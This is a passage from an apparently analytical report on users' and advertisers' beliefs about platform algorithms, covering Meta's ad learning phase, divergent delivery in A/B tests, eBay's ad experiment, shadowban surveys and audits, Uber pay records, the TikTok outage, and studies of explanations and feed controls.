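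These stories show what advertisers believe, but they are poor evidence that editing does harm, because they begin with unusually good results, which tend not to last. Suppose the candle shop's ads bring in ten orders a week on average. By luck alone, the shop will get 14 or more about one week in seven, and the following week it has a one in three chance of getting eight or fewer. If the owner corrected a typo in between, she will probably blame the correction. If she instead leaves every successful campaign alone, frequent success can make that precaution look effective, as it did in the laboratory.

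The belief may still be partly right, since Meta warns that results are less stable while the software adjusts. Loomer changed his mind after he added an ad to a successful campaign and the "Learning" label didn't appear. That was only one campaign, and the software may have been readjusting without the label. Smartly, which sells software that changes advertisers' budgets automatically, says that an edit doesn't make Facebook discard everything it has learned. Smartly would lose customers if edits were harmful, so its claim is weak evidence without data. Meta could settle the question by delaying a random selection of edits for a week and comparing the results.

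Meta is also vague about which edits restart the learning phase. It says that raising a budget from $100 to $101 probably won't, but raising it to $1,000 may. Advertisers have come up with their own rules, such as raising a budget by 15% to 25% at a time. "We only have theories", Loomer wrote. In *Understand How Meta Advertising Actually Works*, from November 2025, he complained about "conspiracy theories" among advertisers and told them to treat Meta's help pages as a foundation of fact. Yet his own campaign had just contradicted one of those pages, which lists adding a new ad among the edits that restart learning. In *New Ads and the Learning Phase*, he suggested that the page might be outdated.

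The rule of 50 events is hardest on small shops. Even in its good months, when €100 of ads brought in €300 of sales, the candle shop would need to spend €500 a week to reach 50 orders of €30 each. At €100 a week it would take five weeks, so an owner who waits for the learning phase to end before changing anything may wait forever. Meta also recommends making several changes at once, so that the campaign has only one learning period, but concedes that this makes it harder to tell which change worked. An owner who follows this advice may get steadier sales, but she loses the chance to compare the changes.

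### Divergent delivery

She could instead run an A/B test, in which Meta randomly divides the audience into two groups and makes each group eligible for a different ad. But the software then shows the ad only to the people in each group who it predicts will respond to it. Each ad therefore reaches a different mix of people, which is called *divergent delivery*. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that this can make the worse ad win.

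Suppose the audience consists of keen buyers and others, and that ad B is better with both:

| | Keen buyers who buy | Others who buy | Keen buyers among those who see the ad | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |
| Ad B | 5% | 1.5% | 20% | 2.2% |

Ad A's result is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%, and ad B's is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 2.2%. The owner sees only the last column and concludes that A is the better ad. If each ad had reached equal numbers of keen buyers and others, B would have had the higher rate, 3.25% to 2.5%. Even with a smaller difference between the audiences, A can still come out ahead. If B's audience is still 20% keen buyers, A has the higher rate whenever more than 40% of its own audience are keen buyers.

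Braun and Schwartz explain why the software would show the worse ad to the better customers. Outside a test, it could stop showing a weak ad. During a test, it has to keep showing both ads, and it gets the most sales from the weak one by showing it to people who respond well to any ad. A reversal is therefore more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign.

They came across the problem in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. Although they had requested the same audience for every ad, women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, most of which pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. A public service ad showing children in a classroom reached an audience that was 57% female, compared with 50.8% for one showing children on a sports field.

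Differences of this size would not reverse the candle shop's result. If keen buyers made up 52.2% of the people who saw ad A and 47.4% of those who saw ad B, B would still win easily. But gender is one of the few traits that Meta reports to advertisers. The software relies more on traits that Meta doesn't report, and the audiences may differ more on those.

Whether this matters depends on what the owner wants to know. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, Braun and Schwartz advise advertisers to keep using A/B tests if they only want to predict which ad will do better on the same platform with the same settings. Ad A would sell more candles there, as long as the software kept sending it to keen buyers. But the owner would be wrong to conclude that customers prefer A's slogan and paint it on the shop window. Braun and Schwartz describe a Fortune 500 company that similarly uses online tests to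 make decisions about its television ads.

### How often the audiences differ

Meta's own researchers have since measured the problem across 181,890 A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). They compared each test's audiences on 86 measures, including age, gender and 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize its data about a person. They divided each difference by the measure's standard deviation and counted any result above 0.2 as meaningful. For a trait that half of all people have, 0.2 corresponds to a gap of about ten percentage points, twice the gender gap between the Detroit officers' ads.

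Of these differences, 22% were above the threshold. Some were deliberate, because many advertisers had given their two ads different target audiences or budgets. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with matching settings, the figure was still 14.4% for campaigns aimed at sales or similar actions, but only about 5% for those aimed at brand awareness. Larger differences make sense in sales campaigns, since the software has to be more selective to find buyers.

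They also looked at 3,204 "Lift" tests, in which Meta withholds an ad from a random group of the people it would have shown it to. Only 0.16% of the differences were above the threshold. The owner can therefore use a Lift test to find out whether an ad increases sales among the people Meta picks for it, but not which of two ads is better, because Meta picks different people for each.

To make the audiences in an A/B test more alike, advertisers have to give both ads the same budget, target audience and placement, tell Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of looking for buyers, and show the ad to each person about once. Burtch and colleagues found only three tests in their sample that met their strictest conditions, and 17 more from a two-year period. Neither set showed clear signs of divergent delivery.

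Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional and useful to advertisers. That description is fair if an advertiser only wants to know what will sell on Meta. But to learn which ad people prefer, a candle shop has to turn off Meta's search for buyers, which is most of what the shop pays Meta for. Such tests are rare, which suggests that hardly any advertisers have learned this from Meta.

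In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) tried to separate the effect of an ad from the effect of its targeting. They ran three versions of an ad on Facebook. The first was generic, and the second looked the same to users but carried text about women that only the software could read. The third displayed the words "Women applicants encouraged". Women made up 34.5%, 36.6% and 35.9% of the three audiences, respectively. The hidden text thus appeared to raise women's share by 2.07 percentage points, and displaying the text appeared to lower that share by 0.68 points.

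The abstract attributes about three quarters of the shift to the algorithm and doesn't mention that none of these differences was statistically significant. With only seven days of data, the true effect of the hidden text could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 1.5 points to a rise of 5.7. The design is clever and deserves a longer trial, but this one provides very little evidence about how Meta's software treats women.

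### Turning the ads off at eBay

A large company can run its own test of whether its ads work. In 2012 eBay was spending heavily on search ads, and its records seemed to justify the expense because many people who clicked on the ads went on to buy something. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested this in experiments published in 2015. eBay first stopped paying some search engines for ads shown to people who searched for its name. Nearly all of those visitors still came, by clicking on the free link. eBay then turned off its other Google search ads in a random selection of American regions and compared sales there with sales elsewhere.

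Sales hardly fell. The ads brought in new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money on regular customers who would have bought anyway. On average, it lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the ads. eBay made the same mistake as the driver who remembered 12 orders after restarting the app. It had excellent records of what people did after clicking on an ad, but no record of what they would have done without it.

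An unknown candle shop shouldn't conclude that its search ads are worthless, since few people would find it without them. It would also struggle to repeat the experiment. Suppose it gets 100 orders in a week without ads and 110 in a week with them. If the owner ran the ads every other week, and sales otherwise varied only by chance, she would need about 33 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would also have to pause her ads for a week at a time, which is a mistake according to the lore about the learning phase.

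eBay held a false belief despite its money and data, but corrected it with a test that it controlled. Most advertisers have only the tests that a platform offers them.

### Advertisers who learn

Some advertisers nevertheless seem to get better at advertising. Tadelis later worked with Meta on an experiment that covered more than 200,000 American advertisers for one week in April 2022. For each advertiser, Meta withheld the ads from a small random group of people and compared their purchases with those of people who could see the ads. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports that each dollar spent on ads brought in an average of $3.31 in revenue.

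Advertisers who had previously spent less than the median on Meta earned about $1.50 in sales per advertising dollar, while those who had spent more earned over $3. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods would roughly break even at $3.31 and lose more than half its advertising money at $1.50.

Experience could explain this gap, but so could better products, since shops whose ads pay off have more reason to keep advertising. Tadelis and colleagues therefore looked at how returns varied with the age of a campaign. Older campaigns earned more only if the advertiser had changed them often. If Meta's software had been doing all the learning, campaigns that nobody touched should have improved too. Returns also rose with age only for advertisers who had installed better tools for tracking customers on their websites.

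This is the best evidence that advertisers learn, though it is weaker than the evidence for the $3.31 estimate. Meta randomized who saw the ads, but not which advertisers edited their campaigns. The count of changes also included pausing a campaign. Pausing failures is useful, but advertisers who do it regularly will be left with old campaigns that do well even if they never learn to make a better ad. Several authors were Meta employees, and Meta paid for part of the others' work.

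The results also count against the advice never to touch an ad that is working. The campaigns with the most edits were the ones whose returns rose with age, which would be unlikely if every edit did lasting damage. An edit could still reduce sales for a few days, which this comparison would not show.

Eight months later, Tadelis and colleagues checked who was still advertising on Meta. Advertisers who had made few changes and had poor tracking tools were less than a third as likely to still be advertising as those who had made many changes and had good tools. Within the first group, advertisers whose ads had paid off well were not significantly more likely to have stayed than those whose ads had done badly. Some of them probably gave up on ads that were working, and others probably kept paying for ads that had done badly.

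An owner who gives up on ads that work may have learned helplessness, but she may also have lacked the tracking to know that they worked, or closed the shop for other reasons. Someone would have to ask her to find out, and researchers have hardly begun to interview small advertisers. The team that conducted the 110 interviews visited only three workplaces, and the practitioners it quotes include people at some of the world's largest advertisers. Most of what advertisers have said publicly about the learning phase comes from people who sell advice or software to other advertisers. Nobody seems to have spent a few months in a shop like the candle seller's, watching what the owner changes when sales drop and what she concludes when they recover.

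## Surveys and audits: how common the beliefs are and how often they are right

Interviewers found many creators who believed in shadowbans, partly because they sought out such creators. A survey can estimate how common such a belief is, and an audit can check whether it is right. Researchers have compared several popular suspicions with records of millions of trips, posts and accounts.

### How many people suspect a shadowban

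The *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, was designed for people under 70 who visit social media at least a few times a week. Respondents chose from a list of experiences. The Center counted a perceived shadowban if they said they either knew or suspected that a platform was blocking their profile, posts or comments from public view or from other users' feeds without notifying them.

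MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2% of users suspected they had been shadowbanned in the past year. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook users, 4.1% for Twitter users, 3.8% for Instagram users and 3.2% for TikTok users. In *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, Thakur, the research director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that the users who believed this were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. When asked for the reason, 39% named their political views and 29% named their positions on social issues.

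The 9.2% includes hunches as well as firm beliefs, and some people may not have had the hunch until they read the list. But the Center didn't screen out people who never post and so have nothing for a platform to hide, so the share among people who do post is probably higher.

Many more people believe that platforms suppress somebody than suspect it has happened to them. In June 2020 the Pew Research Center asked American adults how likely it was that social media sites intentionally censor political views that the sites find objectionable, and 37% said very likely and another 36% somewhat likely. If only about one user in ten suspects a shadowban, most of these people can't have been relying on their own experience.

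Distrust may sustain a belief even when evidence doesn't support it. Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues surveyed 35 people for *More Than Just Data*, and 63% thought companies listen to conversations to target ads. Technical and legal explanations changed few minds, and people who distrusted voice assistants were the most likely to keep the belief. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 77%, even if the sample were random.

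### Digital resignation

Other surveys have measured whether people feel they have any control. Turow, Hennessy and Draper reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) that 58% of Americans both wanted control over what marketers know about them online and had come to accept that they had little. The researchers concluded that most people are resigned to losing their data, contrary to the usual view that people give it to companies because they think a discount is a fair price for it.

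In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow coined the term *digital resignation* for what people feel when they want to control the information that companies hold about them but believe they can't. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies encourage it through their routine practices.

In a later national survey, *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), 80% of respondents said they had little control over how marketers can learn about them online, and 80% agreed that what companies know about them can harm them. The 58% resignation figure from eight years earlier counted only people who agreed with two statements, so the higher percentages don't show that resignation rose.

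According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, Turow defines resignation as the belief that you have no control and that trying to change the situation is pointless. That belief can be true or false, so the definition covers both accurate resignation and learned helplessness.

A survey can't easily separate learned helplessness from an accurate belief that effort makes no difference. Suppose two couriers say that nothing they do affects how many orders they get. One works in a suburb with a single restaurant, and she is right. The other could double her orders by crossing the river, but she stopped trying new things after a bad winter. Only the platform's records or an experiment could show which of them is right. A single survey also can't show whether the second courier lost the will to try or never had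 it.

In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about how marketers can use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for theirs. If resignation came from not understanding the situation, we would expect the opposite. Well-informed people may have correctly concluded that refusing one discount wouldn't protect them, or they may mind less. But in 2023, 63% of Americans didn't know that an online store may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are, and people who don't know the rules may also overlook things they could do.

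The Center's shadowban questionnaire comes closer to testing for helplessness. It asks whether the platform offered a way to fix the problem, whether the person used it, and whether the posts then reappeared. Someone who ignored a remedy that usually works might be helpless or merely resigned.

### Strain among gig drivers

None of these surveys measured helplessness among people who work for an algorithm. The closest study measured psychological strain. *I work hard for the algorithm*, by Duggan, Gruda and Ojo, analyzed 6,505 reviews that American drivers posted on the job site Glassdoor between 2015 and 2020. Drivers for apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash wrote 59% of them, and drivers for employers such as UPS and Domino's wrote the rest. Software counted the words related to stress in each review, such as "anxious", "tense" and "pressure".

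Gig drivers used slightly fewer of these words than the other drivers. But gig drivers who rated their pay more highly used more of them, a link that Duggan and his co-authors did not find among the other drivers. They suggest that good pay on an app requires constantly chasing bonuses and price surges. That is plausible, but word counts are a crude way to test it, since a driver who wrote "good money, no pressure" would have added to the count. The companies also differ in many ways besides their use of algorithms, including whether they offer benefits and steady pay.

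Strain is also a poor measure of helplessness. A driver who works until midnight trying to earn every bonus may be under great strain because she hasn't given up.

### What Uber's records showed

Researchers could test several of the specific suspicions that Uber drivers in Britain held. Uber used to price a trip by distance and time and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which lets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid. One driver asked a passenger and learned that she had paid £64, of which he received £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

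Data protection law in Britain and the European Union entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Ben Ali, the French driver who asked Uber for his, says he got only part of it at best. British drivers instead authorized a nonprofit, Worker Info Exchange, to make the requests and press for answers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the replies for 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each reply came as 40 to 45 files with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They also held a session with 15 drivers to learn what they wanted to know.

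| What drivers suspected | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Uber takes more than 25% | Its median share rose to 29%, and it took over half of some fares |
| Pay has got worse | Hourly pay, including waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 in a year |
| Drivers wait longer for jobs | In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers |
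| Refusing jobs brings fewer offers | Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more jobs |

The records also support Uber's statement that its average share was stable, because the mean was still 25%. If Uber takes 29%, 29%, 30% and 32% of four fares and only 5% of a fifth, the mean is 25%, but Uber has taken more than that from four of the five. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the mean share is 25%, but Uber has kept 31% of the money. The driver with the £32 was right about his trip, but would have been wrong to think that Uber usually took half.

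How much hourly pay fell depends on what counts as working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying one, and by that measure hourly pay fell by 3%. Binns and colleagues also counted the time drivers spent waiting for a job, as an employment tribunal had done, and found a fall of 14%. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

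The drivers blamed the longer waits on recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. They may be right, but the records can't separate the effect of new drivers from the effects of dynamic pricing and changes in traffic and demand. The records also can't show whether refusing jobs brings fewer offers, because drivers who accept more may get better offers as a reward, or may accept more because their offers were better to begin with. The 258 drivers were volunteers and may have had more trouble with Uber than the other 100,000 or so in the country.

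Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict their pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, a model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers concluded that what drivers had learned over the years might no longer help them.

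This is the weakest of their findings. A model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, which would be very unlikely if dynamic pricing had made old experience worthless. The 2022 model may have failed partly because of the records. Uber apparently changed what the original-fare field meant in February 2022 and changed it back a year later, which would have misled any model that used it. Models trained on 2023 did well on 2024, so the new prices followed patterns that drivers could learn.

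### Couriers who ignore the app's advice

Workers can learn more easily when they see the jobs they turned down. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) studied an American company whose couriers shop in stores and deliver the goods. The app shows each courier every available order in her area, with the estimated pay, store and destination, and marks some as recommended. She can pick any order, recommended or not. The data covered 1.2 million orders completed by 5,292 couriers in New York City over 364 days.

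New couriers relied heavily on the recommendations, while experienced ones departed from them more often. Couriers also became faster and more punctual with experience, especially at stores they already knew, and the best performers had a particularly strong preference for familiar options. A courier who knows one store's layout may well have good reason to pass over a recommended order from a store she has never entered.

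This looks like informed adaptation, but Jiang and Sinchaisri's records don't show why couriers made their choices. Some may have avoided recommended orders because they thought the app was using recommendations to get rid of bad jobs, and improved only because they kept returning to the same stores. An experiment could settle whether couriers choose better than the app by hiding the recommendation marks from some experienced couriers and requiring others to follow the recommendations for a week.

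### Hidden accounts on Twitter

Twitter denied shadowbanning and blamed bugs for some of the restrictions users noticed. To test this, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, used a program to examine more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020. The program checked whether Twitter left an account out of search suggestions or search results, or hid its tweets from conversations. Any account it flagged was hidden in one of these ways at the time of the check. The program could not detect other limits, such as a lower ranking in followers' feeds.

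The researchers started with four groups of accounts and then looked at the people those accounts interacted with. The share of hidden accounts was 2.34% around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament. The often-repeated figure of one in 40 describes only the first group. Across all four, the share was about 1.5%, or one in 68.

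The hidden accounts came in clusters. In one network of 703 accounts, about 319 were hidden, when a bug striking at random would have hidden about 16. An account that interacted with a hidden one was nearly four times as likely as average to be hidden itself. This rules out a random bug, but not one triggered by a particular language or hashtag, because people who talk to each other tend to share both. A deliberate policy would also produce clusters, and in 2018 Twitter acknowledged using "how other accounts interact with you" to decide whose posts to make less visible, according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*.

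That essay also compares the one in 40 with the Center's finding that one in 25 American Twitter users believed they had been shadowbanned. The gap doesn't show that many of them were imagining it, because the survey covered a whole year and the crawl only a moment. Someone whom Twitter hid for two weeks in March could be right without appearing in the April figure. In *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, Jaidka, Churina and colleagues checked American accounts up to six times between June 2020 and June 2021 and found that Twitter had limited 6.2% of them at least once. That figure includes a milder measure that placed replies behind a "Show more replies" button.

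So American users suspected limits no more often than Twitter imposed them, though the figures come from different years. But the users who suspected a limit may not have been the ones Twitter limited. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, Twitter limits 62, and 41 suspect they are limited. If the suspicions are unrelated to the limits, only two or three of the 41 will be right. Nobody ran the test on the people who answered the survey, though this would have required little more than asking for their usernames.

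The Center found that Republicans were especially likely to think a platform had shadowbanned them. In *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes found little sign that Twitter was more likely to limit right-wing accounts, after controlling for rudeness, bot-like behavior and network size. This is good evidence against a penalty for conservative opinions as such. But if conservatives were ruder on average, Twitter could still have limited more of them for their rudeness, and those who blamed their politics would have been mistaken only about the reason.

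The triggers also changed. Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with limits in 2020 but no longer were by 2021, so a user who learned to avoid them in 2020 would have been doing so needlessly in 2021. The published version of the audit, *Silenced on social media* (2023), concludes that shadowbans were fairly rare and affected bot-like accounts more than others.

More recently, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026) measured views directly in *Revealing The Secret Power*, using more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election and adjusting for each author's popularity. A typical tweet with a link to another website got about an eighth as much visibility as one without such a link in the Ukraine data, and about a quarter as much in the election data. The linked site's political leaning and reliability made no difference, and the researchers found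 no systematic penalty for any political community.

A campaigner who shares a lot of articles could notice that few people see her posts and wrongly conclude that the platform is hiding her opinions. She could test this by posting the same argument with and without links for a few weeks. Even then she wouldn't know whether the software was penalizing links or only responding to readers who ignore them.

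### TikTok's new owners and a power outage

On January 22, 2026, TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors had taken control of its U.S. business. One of the largest was Oracle, whose head, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users reported that they couldn't upload videos criticizing Trump or the immigration agency ICE, or that such videos got no views. Many of the videos were about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who had both died in shootings in Minneapolis. Thousands of users also had trouble with the app in general.

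*Censorship questions for TikTok* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that TikTok blamed a power outage at a data center for bugs, including a view count of zero on videos that people had watched. Oracle said the weather caused the outage, and a winter storm was hitting much of the country, but many users didn't believe the explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was censoring criticism of Trump. People deleted the app at more than twice the usual rate, although the number of daily users rose by 2%.

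In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics used more than 100,000 videos to test whether censorship or an outage better explained what users saw. If TikTok had been suppressing political videos, those should have declined while other videos did not. The researchers tracked political keywords, such as "ice", "alex pretti" and "trump", alongside "recipe" and "oscar". On January 25, at the time of the reported outage, posts on all these topics fell almost to zero. Posts about ICE and the shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell sharply for both kinds of video, then began to rebound.

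This is strong evidence that the outage caused the general collapse, but the researchers couldn't rule out smaller interventions. TikTok could have hidden a few posts without visibly changing the totals. It could also have suppressed many anti-Trump videos if it had added enough pro-Trump videos containing the same keywords. The researchers also couldn't see private posts, topics outside their list, or what TikTok recommended to any particular person. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that TikTok "can say just about anything" about changes to its algorithm because outsiders can't verify its claims.

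Their study also doesn't explain why some users couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. Jeffrey Epstein was a sex offender whose past connection with Trump had troubled the administration for months. NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) describes an automatic notice that the message might violate TikTok's guidelines and that, "to protect our community", TikTok hadn't sent it. In NPR's tests, only some users could send the word. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was looking for the cause.

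An outage would easily explain a message that failed to send, but it is harder to see how an outage would produce a notice about the guidelines. If TikTok's statement was true, users had discovered by typing one word that its filter was doing something the company did not intend.

### Right about the effect, wrong about the cause

Most of these suspicions contain two claims: that something happened, and why. Measurements can support one and contradict the other.

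| | Example |
|---|---|
| Right about effect and cause | British drivers thought that Uber was taking more than 25% of many fares now that it no longer charged a fixed share |
| Right about effect, wrong about cause | TikTok users who couldn't upload political videos on January 25 blamed censorship |
| Wrong about both | TikTok creators whose videos people had watched took a count of zero as proof that the new owners were hiding them |

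The last two rows are based on the outage, which is the most likely explanation for nearly everyone affected that day but can't be proved for each video. Two creators who saw the same zero could belong in different rows, depending on whether anyone had watched their videos.

Several other beliefs don't fit in the table yet. Users who saw the "Epstein" notice and Uber drivers who blamed new recruits for their longer waits were right about the effects, but the causes are unknown. The couriers in New York can't be sorted because nobody asked them what they believed.

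Such a table also can't provide a success rate for users' beliefs in general, because researchers audit beliefs that are already prominent or that an organization such as Worker Info Exchange has the means to investigate. Thousands of private theories about posting times and phone memory go unaudited, and most of them may be wrong.

The drivers could identify the cause more easily than the TikTok users could. They knew the old rule, Uber had announced that it was changing, and a single passenger's receipt could show that the new share was different. TikTok users also knew of an announced change, but it came three days before an outage that could produce the same symptoms. They lacked a comparison with videos that the new owners had no reason to suppress. For example, a creator who makes political videos could have asked a friend who posts recipes whether the recipe videos had lost their views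 too.

Getting the cause wrong can reduce the consequences a company faces for real misconduct. The TikTok researchers warn of a "Suspect's Dividend", meaning that if people will accuse a platform of political favoritism whatever it does, it has less to lose by practicing it. A mistaken diagnosis can also lead users to seek the wrong remedy. Those who wanted their videos back on January 25 needed the power restored, which a state investigation into censorship could not do.

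## What happens when people are given explanations, controls or appeals

TikTok users who mistook the effects of a power outage for censorship might have been less suspicious if they could have seen what the software was doing. Platforms can explain their algorithms, offer settings that change what the algorithms do, and let people appeal decisions. Experiments on explanations and settings have often measured whether people feel better afterwards, but making people feel better is easier than giving them influence over the algorithms.

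### Showing people what the feed left out

In 2015, Eslami and colleagues asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public post by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of them didn't know that Facebook left posts out of their feeds. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and the other with only the posts Facebook had displayed.

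Some participants had blamed their friends for the gaps. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. Another had never seen a post by one friend and said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". Seeing the columns corrected these mistakes within minutes. Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering once they saw how much of the hidden material didn't interest them. When allowed to rearrange a sample of posts, participants moved only 17% of them between "shown" and "hidden".

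Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email, and 25 said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some clicked "like" more selectively because they now expected each click to affect what they saw. Others clicked "like" more often to keep seeing a friend's posts. One had started liking their own posts to make them more visible. Participants had learned that an algorithm existed but not what its rules were, so they had to guess which habits would influence it, and nobody checked their guesses.

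That is still better than blaming a friend. But the study had no comparison group, and some people would have changed their habits within six months anyway. If the ten who didn't reply had changed nothing, the share who changed would fall from 83% to 63%.

### Settings that do nothing

People may like having a control over an algorithm even if it is fake. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. For some of them, the slider only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the results didn't match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible. A superstition can last a long time if people attribute its failures to their own mistakes.

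The boost in satisfaction was originally about one point on a seven-point scale, but a larger study found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. They randomly gave participants a working slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, a button that only swapped the first two conversations, or no setting at all. The largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. A follow-up with regular Twitter users also found little effect.

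The original slider may have been of some use. Its feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new posts, even if they were random. In the newer test, people could get new posts by scrolling.

Only 28% of the people with the fake slider touched it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may already have been more inclined to feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason for doubt. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

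So a fake control probably won't make many people superstitious within a minute. Real settings may be more misleading because their effects are slow and hard to check. After clicking "see fewer posts like this", a user can't compare her feed with the one she would have had otherwise. If she happens to see fewer such posts that week, she may credit the click, as a courier credits restarting the app.

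False confidence in a setting can also harm people's privacy. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users wrongly believed that turning off Facebook ads based on partners' data would also stop Facebook from tracking them. They also cite an experiment in which people with more detailed control over their personal information chose to share more of it. A company could therefore collect more data by adding privacy settings, even if the settings made no one happier with the service.

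### Explanations that explain nothing

People sometimes accept an explanation without checking whether it gives a reason. In an experiment by Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first with five pages. About 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. 93% agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a photocopier.

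In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read how the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutrients.

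| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is large even for such small groups. The salad result is less certain, because if the explanations had no effect, chance would still put all four salad choosers in one of the first two groups about 9% of the time. The "empty" explanation of the salad also included a promise that participants would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. It gave no details of the calculation, but the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

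A company can easily write a suspension notice that seems to explain the decision but doesn't, whether by accident or on purpose. If a courier is told only that the system detected a violation, she knows no more than before but may be less inclined to object. A better notice would identify the delivery and the alleged violation, so that she could point out any mistake. Researchers could test whether explanations help people find mistakes by giving them a mix of correct and incorrect decisions and counting how many of the incorrect ones they catch. Asking people whether they trust an explanation doesn't measure this.

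### Buttons that barely work

YouTube lets viewers say what they don't want to see, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether this changes their recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* drew on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Mozilla randomly assigned what each volunteer's button did. Some buttons secretly sent YouTube nothing, while the rest sent one of four standard signals. Research assistants then judged whether the videos YouTube recommended afterwards were too similar to the ones people had rejected.

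| Signal sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These effects are hard for one viewer to notice. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that without any signal, about 2.3% of recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. If "Dislike" cuts that by 12%, the viewer will see about 20 such videos per 1,000 recommendations instead of 23. She would have to track about 44,000 recommendations without the signal and as many with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 2,800 of each would be enough for "Don't recommend channel".

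In the survey that accompanied the test, 39.3% of respondents said that using the controls had changed nothing, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Mozilla concluded that they were right. They were nearly right about "Dislike", but probably wrong if they had blocked a channel. One respondent suspected that negative feedback made the recommendations worse, which the test results contradict.

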